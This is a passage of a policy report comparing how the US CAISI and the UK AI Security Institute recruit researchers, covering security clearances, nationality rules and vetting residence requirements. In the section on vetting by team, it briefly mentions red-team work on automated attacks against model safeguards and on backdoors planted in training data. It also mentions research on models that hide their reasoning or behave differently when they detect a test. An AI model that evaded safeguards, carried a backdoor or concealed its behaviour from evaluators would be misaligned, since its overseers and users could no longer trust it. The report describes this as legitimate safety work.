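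| Source | Applicants and period | Stages covered | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Whole government, October to December 2025 | Complete process | 92 days, first published as 104 | 205 days |
| ClearanceJobs | Industry, October to December 2025, fastest 90% | Complete process | 156 days | 227 days |
| ClearanceJobs | Industry, apparently mid-2026 | Complete process | 197 days | 243 days |
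| Performance Accountability Council | DCSA cases, end of March 2026, fastest 90% | Investigation only | 44 days | 57 days |

The government-wide figures are probably the closest guide for someone joining CAISSI as an employee. If a Top Secret clearance took 205 days and the process began on the first day, a researcher on a four-year appointment would spend about a seventh of it waiting. Approval for SCI could take longer.

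Adjudication has replaced investigation as the slowest stage for industry applicants. In the latest figures, a Top Secret case takes 20 days to start, 97 days to investigate and 126 days to adjudicate. For a Secret clearance, adjudication takes 117 of the 197 days. The council described investigations in early 2026 as the fastest in over a decade.

Artificial intelligence may speed up some of the work. A DCSA official said the agency was trying to use it for "little tiny decisions" that staff would then review (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The headline refers to background checks, however, and the complete process still took industry applicants months in the newest figures. Delays also affect agencies involved in AI security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run the new classified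 testing process, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

All these figures warrant some caution. GAO found inaccurate and incomplete statistics in the data that officials used to oversee clearances in 2024. It traced some of the timing errors to a mistake in DCSA's calculations and found that officials were not measuring part of the time needed to start a case. Jones noticed that the council had changed its Secret figure for late 2025 from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision.

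The averages also don't separate naturalised citizens from people born in the United States, so they can't show whether naturalised citizens wait longer, and they don't cover refusals. Applicants with close family abroad may wait longer because investigators have more contacts to examine and may be unable to check facts in a country such as Iran. Many of these applicants may be in the slowest tenth of cases, which figures for the fastest 90% leave out. For the Iranian-born researcher, 205 days is probably an optimistic estimate.

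### Interim clearances and moves between agencies

Under Executive Order 12968, an agency may grant a person temporary access to classified information before the investigation ends. It may do so in "exceptional circumstances", and only for the particular kinds of information the work requires. Officials carry out an initial review first, and access ends immediately if they later refuse the full clearance.

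Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that these interim clearances can save several months. But some agencies use them more than others, and some restrict the holder's work so heavily that the clearance is of little use. Interim clearances suit people with uncomplicated histories. An initial review of the Iranian-born researcher's form would show close relatives in Iran, so the researcher seems unlikely to get one.

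A researcher who already holds a clearance should be able to take it from one agency to another. Clinton's order requires agencies to accept each other's investigations and decisions unless they have substantial information that the person may not meet the standards. In exceptional circumstances, it also lets agency heads add checks for certain sensitive programmes and temporary assignments.

In practice, a move can still take weeks or months. According to the Institute for Law & AI, agencies cooperate poorly, follow different review procedures and interpret standards differently, including those on past drug use. One expert said delays occur even when the existing clearance meets or exceeds the level the new job requires. Another said contractors' employees can have even more trouble than government staff.

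Clearances also lapse. A contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance, although a recent favourable decision may speed up the process. A researcher who left a defence contractor for a frontier lab three years ago would therefore have to be cleared again.

### Which CAISSI work needs a clearance

CAISSI requires a clearance for only some jobs. NIST required one for the 2026 cyber post but not for the frontier assessment post, and the evaluations CAISSI leads are unclassified. Some of its work with outside partners is also public. In October 2026, the company Scale partnered with CAISSI to publish DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

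The need for a clearance therefore seems to depend on the task. Researchers who test models with unclassified material don't need one, but those who use intelligence reports or take part in another agency's classified tests do. CAISI works with intelligence agencies on some evaluations, so even a member of an unclassified team might need a clearance to join some projects.

### The move to classified testing in 2026

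President Trump expanded classified AI testing on 2 June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

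The order gives the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they design the process, but the order does not mention CAISI, as CAISSI was then called. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and must consult several named officials, who do not include the director of NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work, so the NSA could still ask CAISSI for help.

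CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop until they had put the new order into effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from that June. The Standing openly criticises the instruction, but in November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why.

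The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, and critics complained that the government had revealed very little about how it tests models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

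The order requires classified benchmarking only for cyber capabilities, so CAISSI could keep its work on chemistry, biology or AI agents unpublished without classifying it, and uncleared employees could still do that work. They could see their own results but would lose the chance to publish them, which may matter to researchers used to academic credit.

In cyber testing, by contrast, an uncleared researcher could write practice tasks, build testing software or study how a model behaves on unclassified problems, but could not see classified tasks, thresholds or results. If a model did badly on a classified test, the researcher could not examine the test to find out why, although working that out is a large part of what lab researchers have to offer.

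Outside experts have the same difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts able to catch its mistakes. Trump's order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but recipients will need clearances if an assessment stays classified.

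Executive Order 12968 allows foreign nationals at most limited access to classified information, so they would be excluded from most classified testing even if Congress relaxed the pay restriction and CAISI dropped its citizenship rule.

CAISI will need more cleared staff if it wants a substantial part in the new cyber tests. It could hire lab researchers for unclassified work and sponsor them for a clearance in the meantime. Or it could accept only applicants who already hold a clearance, as NIST did for the cyber post. That would be faster, but it would favour applicants from the military, the intelligence agencies and defence contractors over those from the labs.

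## UK nationality rules for civil service posts

British law allows many foreign nationals to join the civil service, whereas CAISI hires only citizens. Irish citizens and citizens of Commonwealth countries such as India, Canada and Nigeria can hold most civil service posts if they have permission to work in the UK, but American, Chinese and Iranian citizens generally cannot. AISI nonetheless says it can appoint people of almost any nationality to technical posts, though it does not explain how the law permits this.

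AISI belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the Prime Minister decided to move it to the Cabinet Office and divide DSIT's functions among several departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *AI Security Institute*, AISI's page on the government website, confirms that it is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, runs the civil service and issues the nationality rules.

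### Who may normally join

The current Civil Service Nationality Rules are in the Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023). UK nationals, who include British citizens and citizens of British overseas territories, may in principle hold any post. Unless a post is reserved for UK nationals, it is also open to:

- Irish citizens;
- Commonwealth citizens, and a very small group called British protected persons;
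- citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland with status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which protects Europeans who lived in the UK before the end of 2020;
- some Turkish workers with rights under an older European agreement;
- certain relatives of these European and Turkish citizens, whatever the relative's own nationality.

For most Europeans, eligibility now depends on when they came to the UK. The *European Communities (Employment in the Civil Service) Order 1991* had opened posts to citizens of European Community countries, but Brexit ended that arrangement. A French engineer who has lived in London since 2018 and has settled status can still join the civil service, but one who arrived on a work visa in 2023 generally cannot.

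The rules on relatives can produce odd results. An American with status under the EU Settlement Scheme who is married to a German may be eligible, but an American married to a British citizen generally is not, because the rules give British citizens' relatives no special treatment.

Someone with two nationalities needs only one that qualifies, so an American who also holds Irish citizenship can apply. A stateless person cannot join the civil service. Employers in Britain usually cannot reject people because of their nationality, but the Equality Act 2010 allows these restrictions.

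The Home Office tells its job applicants that Commonwealth citizens must also have the right to work in the UK.

About 75% of civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and European citizens, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment*. The figure is probably old, because the guidance also treats all European Economic Area citizens as eligible, which has not been true since Brexit.

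### The ban on employing aliens

The Act of Settlement of 1700 and an Act of 1919 generally prohibit the government from employing aliens as civil servants. An alien here is anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person. The *Aliens’ Employment Act 1955*, as amended, sets out the exceptions.

One exception covers the Europeans and Turkish workers described above. Another covers suitable posts outside the UK, mainly local jobs in embassies and consulates. Ministers could in principle use the second exception for researchers based in San Francisco, but AISI's careers page lists only British offices, with occasional remote work abroad.

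Anyone else needs an aliens' certificate. The Cabinet Office's *Annex C Flowchart for checking eligibility* (2021) makes this the last option officials consider before rejecting a candidate. The minister responsible for the post issues the certificate with the consent of the Prime Minister, who is also Minister for the Civil Service.

A certificate can cover a named person in a particular job only if the minister is satisfied either that no suitably qualified British subject is available or that the candidate has "exceptional qualifications or experience" for the work. A certificate can also cover foreigners generally in a class of jobs, but only if the minister finds that suitably qualified British subjects are not readily available or are too few.

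The British test for named people is easier to meet than the American one, under which a single qualified citizen can block the request. A minister can appoint a researcher with exceptional experience even if several qualified British people have applied. Experience training frontier models could be enough to meet the test.

The 1955 Act replaced a stricter wartime rule, Defence Regulation 60D. Under that rule, the government could employ an alien temporarily if the person had special qualifications and suitably qualified British subjects were not readily available, according to Hansard (1955), the official record of parliamentary debates. The Act made the power permanent and, for named people, required only one of these two conditions.

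A certificate lasts up to five years. The candidate must go through the normal recruitment process and receives a conditional appointment, which the department can make permanent if they later become eligible, for example by becoming British. Most people who arrive on a work visa cannot become citizens within five years, so a researcher who wanted to stay longer would probably need a second certificate.

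The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Nationality Rules* (2007), older guidance for recruiters, shows that a certificate for one person could involve a lot of work. The department first had to establish that the candidate could legally work in the UK. It then wrote to the Cabinet Office, saying where it had advertised the post, how many people had applied and how the interviews had gone. Before the certificate expired, the department had to try to replace the employee with a suitably qualified person who met the ordinary rules. The Cabinet Office may have changed this procedure since, but the current rules still include the five-year limit and the conditions for renewal.

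### Reserved posts

A reserved post is open only to UK nationals. Every post in the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ is reserved automatically. Diplomatic posts are normally reserved too, and ministers can reserve posts in defence intelligence.

Elsewhere, a minister can reserve a post only if the work involves at least one of the following:

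- access to intelligence from MI5, MI6 or GCHQ;
- access to other information that could damage national security if someone leaked or misused it;
- access to other information whose misuse could harm the UK's interests or its citizens' safety;
- border control or immigration decisions.

The minister must also decide that the post requires "special allegiance to the Crown". The minister may therefore reserve a post that involves sensitive work, but does not have to.

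Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status are ineligible for reserved posts, and an aliens' certificate does not change this. The *Aliens' Employment Act 1955* applies the reserved-post restriction only to the exception for Europeans, but under the Cabinet Office rules, non-UK nationals can "under no circumstances" be employed in these posts. A department may also require British citizens to have lived in the UK for a certain period, or consider their parents' nationality, so a naturalised researcher might still be excluded.

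Some of AISI's work with national security agencies could meet the definition, but its careers page doesn't mention reserved posts. A post can also require vetting without being reserved, as the security engineer post advertised in July 2026 did.

### AISI's rules for technical and non-technical staff

For technical roles, AISI says it "can hire almost all nationalities and sponsor visas". It doesn't list the nationalities it cannot hire. Applicants for non-technical roles must meet the ordinary civil service rules.

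AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical researchers with ideas for controlling future AI agents, is slightly more cautious. It says AISI "may be able to" offer roles to people of any nationality, and encourages people to apply even if they do not meet the standard requirements.

Because the rules distinguish technical from non-technical work, an American engineer who trains models at a lab could apply for a research post at AISI, while an American colleague who writes the lab's safety policies would generally be ineligible for a policy post there.

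AISI has not applied the more generous rule to every technical vacancy. In an undated advertisement for research scientists, copied on a job board, AISI listed only the ordinary eligible groups. DSIT, its parent department at the time, said it could not sponsor visas "through this campaign" because its licence to sponsor foreign workers covered only certain roles. The jobs were clearly technical, since they called for a strong background in machine learning or a related field, and they paid £85,000 to £135,000. The base salaries are lower than those in the *Expression of Interest*, which suggests that the advertisement is older and that AISI may have widened its policy since. Applicants still need to check the notice for each post.

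AISI's summary of the non-technical rules also appears more generous than the law. It lists indefinite leave to remain, the UK's main form of permanent residence, as one way to qualify. Under the 1955 Act, indefinite leave obtained through an ordinary work visa is not enough. Except for some Turkish workers, holders must have received it through the EU Settlement Scheme, or before the end of 2020 while meeting that scheme's conditions. An American who settled in the UK after years on a work visa would normally still need an aliens' certificate. AISI may be using the phrase as shorthand for the European categories, or it may have a certificate that covers other settled residents.

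### The legal basis for AISI's technical hiring

No known public source identifies the legal mechanism that lets AISI appoint technical staff from outside the normally eligible groups. It is most likely an aliens' certificate, because the other exceptions cover only posts abroad and people with European or Turkish rights.

A certificate for a whole class of jobs would fit AISI's practice best. It would let AISI tell applicants in advance that it can hire people of almost any nationality, without first showing that each person is exceptional. It would also explain why the policy covers only technical roles, since a minister could more easily find a shortage of machine-learning researchers than of policy analysts. AISI could instead obtain a separate certificate for each successful candidate, which would fit the words "may be able to" in the *Expression of Interest* slightly better.

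The government could settle the question by publishing the certificate. It already has to give Parliament an annual list of all certificates in force and the number of people employed under them. No list that names AISI is readily available online.

The legal basis for an appointment would matter to a foreign researcher deciding whether to leave a lab, because a later minister could revoke the certificate permitting the appointment or decline to issue another. AISI does not state on its public recruitment pages whether an applicant's appointment would depend on a certificate.

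### Evidence on the nationality of AISI's staff

AISI does not appear to have published a breakdown of its staff by nationality. Civil service statistics would not provide one either, because departments report their employees' "national identity", according to the Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026). National identity is how people describe themselves, for example as Scottish or British, and it can differ from their citizenship.

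Even a complete list of aliens' certificates would omit Indian, Canadian and Irish staff, who don't need certificates. It would count only foreign staff employed under one, such as Americans and Chinese citizens.

AISI has at least one documented foreign appointee in a senior technical role, Xander Davies, the American head of its red team. The New York Times did not explain the legal basis for the appointment, and Davies could have another nationality or status that meets the ordinary rules. One case also cannot show how easily AISI can recruit foreigners from the labs.

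AISI does not give the citizenship of the other senior researchers it has hired from the labs.

### The four researchers

The table shows how the nationality rules apply to the four invented researchers, assuming the post is not reserved and AISI follows the policy on its careers page.

| Researcher | Non-technical role | Technical role | Permission to work in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| London researcher | Eligible | Eligible | Already has it |
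| H-1B holder | Eligible as a Commonwealth citizen | Eligible | Needs a visa |
| Green-card holder | Ineligible | Probably eligible | Needs a visa |
| Iranian-born American | Ineligible | Probably eligible | Needs a visa |

The London researcher can apply for either kind of role and is the only one of the four who could hold a reserved post.

The H-1B holder is in a much better position in London than in Washington. Indian citizenship satisfies the ordinary British nationality rules, so this researcher needs no certificate. The visa could still be a problem, because AISI offers sponsorship for technical roles but not for non-technical ones. The researcher might therefore be eligible for a policy post but lack permission to take it.

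Chinese citizenship excludes the green-card holder from non-technical roles, and US permanent residence doesn't affect British eligibility. A technical role is probably possible, but AISI doesn't say whether "almost all nationalities" includes Chinese citizens.

The Iranian-born American meets CAISSI's citizenship rule but not the ordinary British one, since neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the Commonwealth. AISI's statement should cover a US citizen in a technical role, and AISI already employs at least one US citizen. However, this researcher, the H-1B holder and the green-card holder all live in the United States, so they may lack the recent UK residence that security vetting usually requires.

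## UK vetting levels and residence requirements

AISI can appoint people of almost any nationality to technical posts, but some of these require security vetting, for which candidates usually need several years of recent UK residence. A researcher who moves to London from a San Francisco lab could join some AISI teams after basic checks, but might have to wait two to ten years to join others.

The vetting level a person needs depends largely on which of three classes of government information they will use. Most information is OFFICIAL, according to *Government security vetting*, a guide by the think tank Institute for Government. A leak of SECRET information could threaten someone's life or damage the country's security or foreign relations. A leak of TOP SECRET information could cause deaths or do exceptionally grave damage to British forces.

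### Baseline Personnel Security Standard

BPSS is a pre-employment check, not a security clearance. Every civil servant must pass it, as must contractors and temporary staff with any access to government information or property. According to the UK Government's *National security vetting*, the employer verifies the candidate's identity, right to work in the UK and employment history, and checks for unspent convictions (those the candidate must still declare by law).

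Staff who have passed only BPSS can use OFFICIAL information. In exceptional cases they may also see SECRET material under supervision, if their security team authorises it in writing.

Candidates from abroad can pass BPSS, though they may have to supply more documents. Under the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), departments verify the past three years of employment and look into any time overseas totalling six months or more in that period. Departments may ask recent arrivals for a police certificate from their previous country, if one is available. The newer *Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024) also includes overseas residence checks.

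### Counter Terrorist Check and Security Check

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), a unit of the Cabinet Office, carries out the deeper checks for most of government. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) is for people who work near public figures at risk of attack, handle information useful to terrorists, or enter certain sensitive sites without an escort. CTC clearance does not give routine access to SECRET material.

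For a CTC, the candidate fills in a security questionnaire. Officials then check the employer's records, spent and unspent convictions, and Security Service (MI5) files. They interview the candidate only if a concern remains or MI5 recommends it.

The Security Check (SC) adds a search of the candidate's credit and financial history. It allows long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Some people need an SC even though they handle few secret documents, for example because they will learn enough to piece together a full picture of a SECRET project. Others need one to read certain classified material from another country, which could include test results that American agencies share with AISI.

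Officials must review a civil servant's CTC or SC clearance within ten years. For some contractors, the limit is five years for CTC and seven for SC. The organisation that bears the risk can set a shorter period or review an individual early.

### Developed Vetting

Developed Vetting (DV) allows frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material. Staff also need it to see any TOP SECRET codeword material, which the government restricts to people cleared for a particular subject. Officials examine the same records as for an SC and also review the candidate's finances in full, including money and debts shared with a partner. A trained officer interviews the candidate and speaks to referees. Officials review the clearance within seven years.

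The interview usually lasts about three hours and is mostly held by video call, according to UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The officer asks about family, finances, foreign travel, general political views, hobbies and any past drug use. Candidates may also have to provide documents on their savings and investments, so a lab researcher should expect questions about company shares. UKSV's guidance sets no minimum number of drug-free years. Its officers look for anything that would expose the candidate to bribery or blackmail. UKSV warns that it may refuse or withdraw clearance if it finds that someone lied.

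The government also has enhanced versions of SC and DV for a small number of roles. None of the AISI advertisements discussed below mentions either.

### Sponsors, decisions and refusals

As in the United States, researchers cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An employer has to sponsor them, confirm that the job requires the clearance and complete BPSS first. The employer, rather than the researcher, owns the clearance.

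UKSV gathers the evidence, and the decision is made by UKSV, the department or a security unit shared by several departments, depending on the case. Instead of refusing clearance, they can grant it with conditions. According to the UK Government's *SC*, a guide for applicants, officials may restrict what a person can do with a clearance, or schedule a further review of one particular risk 18 months to two years after granting it. A researcher with relatives in a hostile country might therefore receive a limited clearance.

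External candidates have fewer rights than existing staff when refused clearance. The law does not require the government to give a new recruit its reasons for a refusal on security grounds, though UKSV says it will do so where possible. Employees and contractors can appeal within the organisation and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but applicants without a job offer cannot. UKSV's wording does not make clear whether someone with only a conditional offer can appeal.

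UKSV advises candidates not to leave their current job until the sponsor confirms the clearance and a start date. Waiting may delay a lab researcher's move, but it avoids the risk of resigning early and ending up with neither job.

### Level 1B and the abandoned reform

The names BPSS, CTC, SC and DV are still current, although the government planned to replace some of them. In October 2022 UKSV introduced Level 1B as part of a programme to transform vetting. The government now describes Level 1B alongside CTC, with the same checks and access. AISI still refers to CTC in its advertisements.

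The Cabinet Office closed its vetting transformation programme in 2024 (Dunton, 2024). Departments that use UKSV said they could not afford the programme and preferred smaller improvements. UKSV was still using its own name when it updated its contact page in August 2026.

Another reform may follow from the case of Peter Mandelson, whom the government appointed ambassador to Washington before his vetting was complete and later dismissed. In April 2026 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, commissioned Sir Adrian Fulford to lead a review of the lessons for national security vetting, according to the UK Government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026). The government also suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV's recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. The review was due to take about two months, but the government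 had not published it by 16 October, when the Foreign Affairs Committee asked in its *Mandelson report* (2026) what was causing the delay.

### Why residence matters more than nationality

The US government normally clears only its own citizens, but Britain can clear foreign nationals at any level if investigators can find out enough about them. However, only UK nationals can hold reserved posts.

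Most of the records that investigators use are British. A UK credit agency has little on someone who arrived last month, and British police files do not show an offence in California unless American authorities have passed it on. A clean result for a new arrival may mean only that there were no records to search. The Cabinet Office therefore expects candidates to have lived in the UK long enough for "meaningful checks", though it says a lack of residence is "not necessarily a bar" because officials may be able to get the information another way. For instance, the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)* says that SC includes a check of overseas records "where appropriate".

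A five-year residence requirement can favour a foreign national over a British citizen. An Indian engineer who has lived in London for the past six years would meet it, while a British engineer who spent those years at a lab in San Francisco would not, and might have to wait years after coming home. Yet only the British engineer would be eligible for a reserved post.

UKSV's officers may still consider nationality, together with time spent abroad and foreign connections, especially in countries with which Britain has "more challenging relationships", according to UKSV's *Vetting explained*. Depending on the level, the Cabinet Office's 2018 policy also allows searches of police and MI5 records on partners, recent former partners, parents, a partner's parents and people who live with the candidate. These searches would probably find very little about parents who have never left Iran.

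### Two, five or ten years

AISI has given applicants different figures for how long they need to have lived in the UK. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI says that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence and DV at least ten. Its job advertisements contain other figures for both SC and DV:

- For a strategic awareness post, in an advertisement online by October 2025, AISI asked for at least two years for SC.
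- For a post modelling the risks of AI agents, with a deadline of 8 March 2026, it gave two years for SC and "around 5 years" for DV.
- For the security engineering post advertised in July 2026, it gave five years for SC.
- For a chemical and biological research post, with a deadline of 6 September 2026, it gave five years for SC and around ten for DV.

The government's description of the vetting levels gives no minimum number of years of UK residence. The Cabinet Office's 2018 policy gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the level, so AISI's two-year figure is below that range. The Welsh Youth Parliament, another public body, asks for three years' residence from applicants who need vetting (*Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?*, 2020).

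For DV, ten years is the better guide. AISI uses it on its careers page and in its most recent advertisement that mentions DV, and it matches the top of the Cabinet Office's range. The five-year figure appears in only one of these advertisements. It may be a mistake, or the team may have been willing to accept candidates with less UK residence.

The evidence on SC is more evenly divided. AISI's two latest advertisements that require SC both give five years, so AISI may have become stricter during 2026 without updating its careers page. It has not explained the difference, which could also reflect the two posts' particularly sensitive fields, secure computing and biological weapons research. AISI qualifies most of these figures with "usually", "normally" or "typically", though its strategic awareness advertisement set two years as a firm minimum. A candidate who has lived in the UK for three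 years should therefore ask the recruiting team before ruling out an SC post.

### Vetting requirements by team

By default, AISI requires BPSS and a criminal record check, and strongly prefers people eligible for CTC. It states any higher requirement in the job advertisement. AISI used the default for its general call for researchers with ideas about controlling future AI agents, and for two research teams that work closely with the labs.

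AISI's misuse red team is part of its wider red team. A new recruit might build automated attacks on a model's safeguards or study how someone could plant a backdoor in its training data, according to AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a recruitment notice with a deadline of 30 September 2026. The team shares its findings with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The other is the model transparency team, which studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when they detect a test. Its staff have access to several labs' reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before it answers. They may also review a lab's safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough to release. The notice for these posts, AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, closed on 7 June 2026 and had no SC or DV requirement.

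The other teams' requirements are higher. The strategic awareness team forecasts AI progress and briefs senior officials. In *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, AISI required SC and a willingness to undergo DV if necessary. For *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, it only preferred candidates eligible for SC, but warned that they might need DV. The team hiring for that role draws on expertise from the national security agencies to work out how people could lose control of AI agents.

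The chemical and biological team has the strictest rule of those compared here. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* requires the successful candidate to pass SC before appointment and also undergo DV. The researcher would study whether specialised biological models could help someone cause harm and whether technical safeguards could prevent it. AISI planned for the team to work more closely with the security services over the following year.

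| Post | Advertised or closing date | Vetting | UK residence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic awareness | By October 2025 | SC; DV if required | At least 2 years for SC |
| Agent risk modelling | March 2026 | SC eligibility preferred; DV possible | 2 years for SC, about 5 for DV |
| Model transparency | June 2026 | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | None |
| Security engineering | July 2026 | SC | 5 years for SC |
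| Chemical and biological research | September 2026 | SC and DV | 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV |
| Misuse red team | September 2026 | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | None |

The level of vetting depends more on access to government secrets than on how dangerous or commercially valuable the work is. A member of the misuse red team may discover how to make a leading model give harmful help, and a member of the transparency team may read material that a lab would never show a competitor. AISI can employ both with BPSS alone, though it prefers that they also be able to pass a CTC. It does not explain this preference, but one official reason for a CTC is proximity to public figures at risk, and AISI's headquarters are in Whitehall, close to ministers.

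A newly arrived researcher can therefore do much of the work AISI wants lab researchers to do, including attacking safeguards, running experiments on models and assessing the labs' safety claims. They normally could not take the biological or security engineering posts, or use intelligence on who might misuse a model. They could join the agent risk team, but might have to leave the room when colleagues discuss classified evidence.

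AISI's chemical and biological application form also asks whether the candidate is a citizen of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. AISI does not list citizenship of these countries as a requirement. It may ask because partner governments restrict who can see their intelligence.

AISI does not expect applicants to hold a clearance. In its chemical and biological job notice, it offers to sponsor the successful candidate for one, and since at least 2018 Cabinet Office policy has discouraged departments from requiring an existing clearance except for urgent, short-term posts. NIST required a current clearance for CAISI's 2026 cyber post. An American who had worked only at private labs therefore could not have applied for that post, although a British researcher with an equivalent career in London could apply for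 AISI's most sensitive ones.

### The four researchers after a move to London

The London researcher meets the residence requirement at every level. The other three would start with no UK residence if they moved to Britain. The table shows when they would normally meet the requirement for each level.

| Time in the UK | Vetting normally possible | Examples of AISI work |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | BPSS, with checks on time overseas | Misuse red team, model transparency |
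| Two years | CTC, and SC under AISI's general figure | Strategic awareness, on the 2025 terms |
| Five years | SC under AISI's stricter figure | Security engineering |
| Ten years | DV | Chemical and biological research |

All three could apply for the misuse red team on arrival if they had visas, though the green-card holder's eligibility would also depend on whether AISI's "almost all nationalities" includes Chinese citizens. They would probably need American police certificates, and anyone who had recently lived in another country might need one from there too.

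After two years, the H-1B holder would have the simplest case of the three for SC clearance. Indian citizenship does not disqualify an applicant, and investigators could ask American authorities about the years in San Francisco. The green-card holder and the Iranian-born American would face more questions about nationality or family, and either might receive a clearance with restrictions. The Iranian-born American's US passport may reassure officials, but their parents and brother would still be in Iran.

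After ten years, all three would normally have lived in Britain long enough for DV. They might also have become British citizens, who can apply for reserved posts, subject to any extra conditions on residence or parentage. But time in the UK cannot remove a concern about close relatives abroad, and DV officers would examine those relationships in far more depth than officials do for SC. The Iranian-born American could therefore meet the residence requirement and still be refused.

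Each aliens' certificate lasts at most five years. If AISI appoints non-Commonwealth staff under these certificates, the green-card holder and the Iranian-born American could each reach the stricter SC threshold just as their first certificate expired, about five years before they would normally qualify for DV.

### Processing times and past delays

UKSV does not publish current average vetting times. The National Audit Office reported that UKSV received about 164,700 applications a year for CTC and SC from 2018–19, and 17,900 for DV. The total has probably grown since. *UK Security Vetting hits new modernisation milestone with move to cloud* (Markson, 2025) gives a figure of more than 230,000 cases a year, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of check.

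The only published targets for vetting times are a few years old. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) reports that UKSV aimed at the time to complete CTC and SC cases within 25 days and DV cases within 95, but was missing those targets. Demand had risen as COVID-19 restrictions eased, and performance fell sharply in 2021–22, especially for DV. UKSV started a recovery plan in January 2022.

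According to Dunton, the auditors concluded that delays were hampering government and putting national security at risk. They found that an earlier attempt to modernise UKSV's computer systems had run almost 50% over budget before it failed in 2021. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then accused the Cabinet Office of "failing to get a grip" on vetting.

Performance has since improved, at least by the government's own measures. UKSV finished its recovery programme on 1 April 2024 and was meeting all its targets for CTC, SC and DV, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a written answer to Parliament by Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025). Jarvis repeated in April 2026 that UKSV was meeting its targets, but declined to say how long the slowest case had taken, saying that detailed figures could harm national security.

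Vetting times vary widely. The Institute for Government says BPSS can take weeks or less and DV can take more than six months. UKSV vetted Mandelson for DV in 36 days, between 23 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, according to the *2026 Statement on Security Vetting* (Starmer, 2026). That period included Christmas and two interviews, but he was about to become ambassador to Washington, so his case is probably not typical.

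A few months of processing is the main delay before a DV post for the London researcher, but it adds little to the wait of about ten years for someone who has just arrived from San Francisco. Processing may also take longer for applicants with long histories abroad, but the government publishes no separate figures for them.

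## How much of the talent pool the rules exclude

CAISI's citizenship rule may exclude from about a third to more than half of the leading AI researchers in the United States. Nobody can give a firmer figure, because the frontier labs do not publish how many of their researchers are US citizens, and the best-known studies of AI talent recorded where people were born or educated rather than their citizenship. Those studies also did not record years of UK residence, which matters more than nationality for AISI's technical posts, so they help little in judging AISI's rules.

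### Birth, education, nationality and clearance

It is easy to confuse people born abroad, people educated abroad, foreign nationals, and people who could not get a security clearance. The groups overlap, but each includes people who are not in the others.

Many foreign-born researchers have become US citizens, and some people born abroad to American parents are citizens from birth. An Iranian-born US citizen, for example, would count as foreign-born in any survey but meets every citizenship rule for federal employment.

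Education is an even weaker guide to citizenship. An engineer from Ohio with a master's degree from Oxford is "foreign-educated" under some definitions but has always been a US citizen. The opposite mistake also happens. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* describes Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Wang grew up in China and earned a first degree at Berkeley, so researchers who sort people by first degree would class Wang as American.

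CAISSI's rule depends only on current citizenship, so foreign nationals become eligible on the day they naturalise, wherever they were born or educated.

An agency may refuse a security clearance even to a citizen. Adjudicators decide each case separately, so a list of birthplaces can't show how many people would be refused.

Outsiders can struggle to establish the citizenship of even well-known researchers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Reuters tried to find out whether the order might affect Chris Olah, Andrej Karpathy and Amanda Askell, three prominent Anthropic staff born abroad, but could not determine their citizenship, according to LBC, a British broadcaster. Anthropic declined to comment on whether such staff would lose access.

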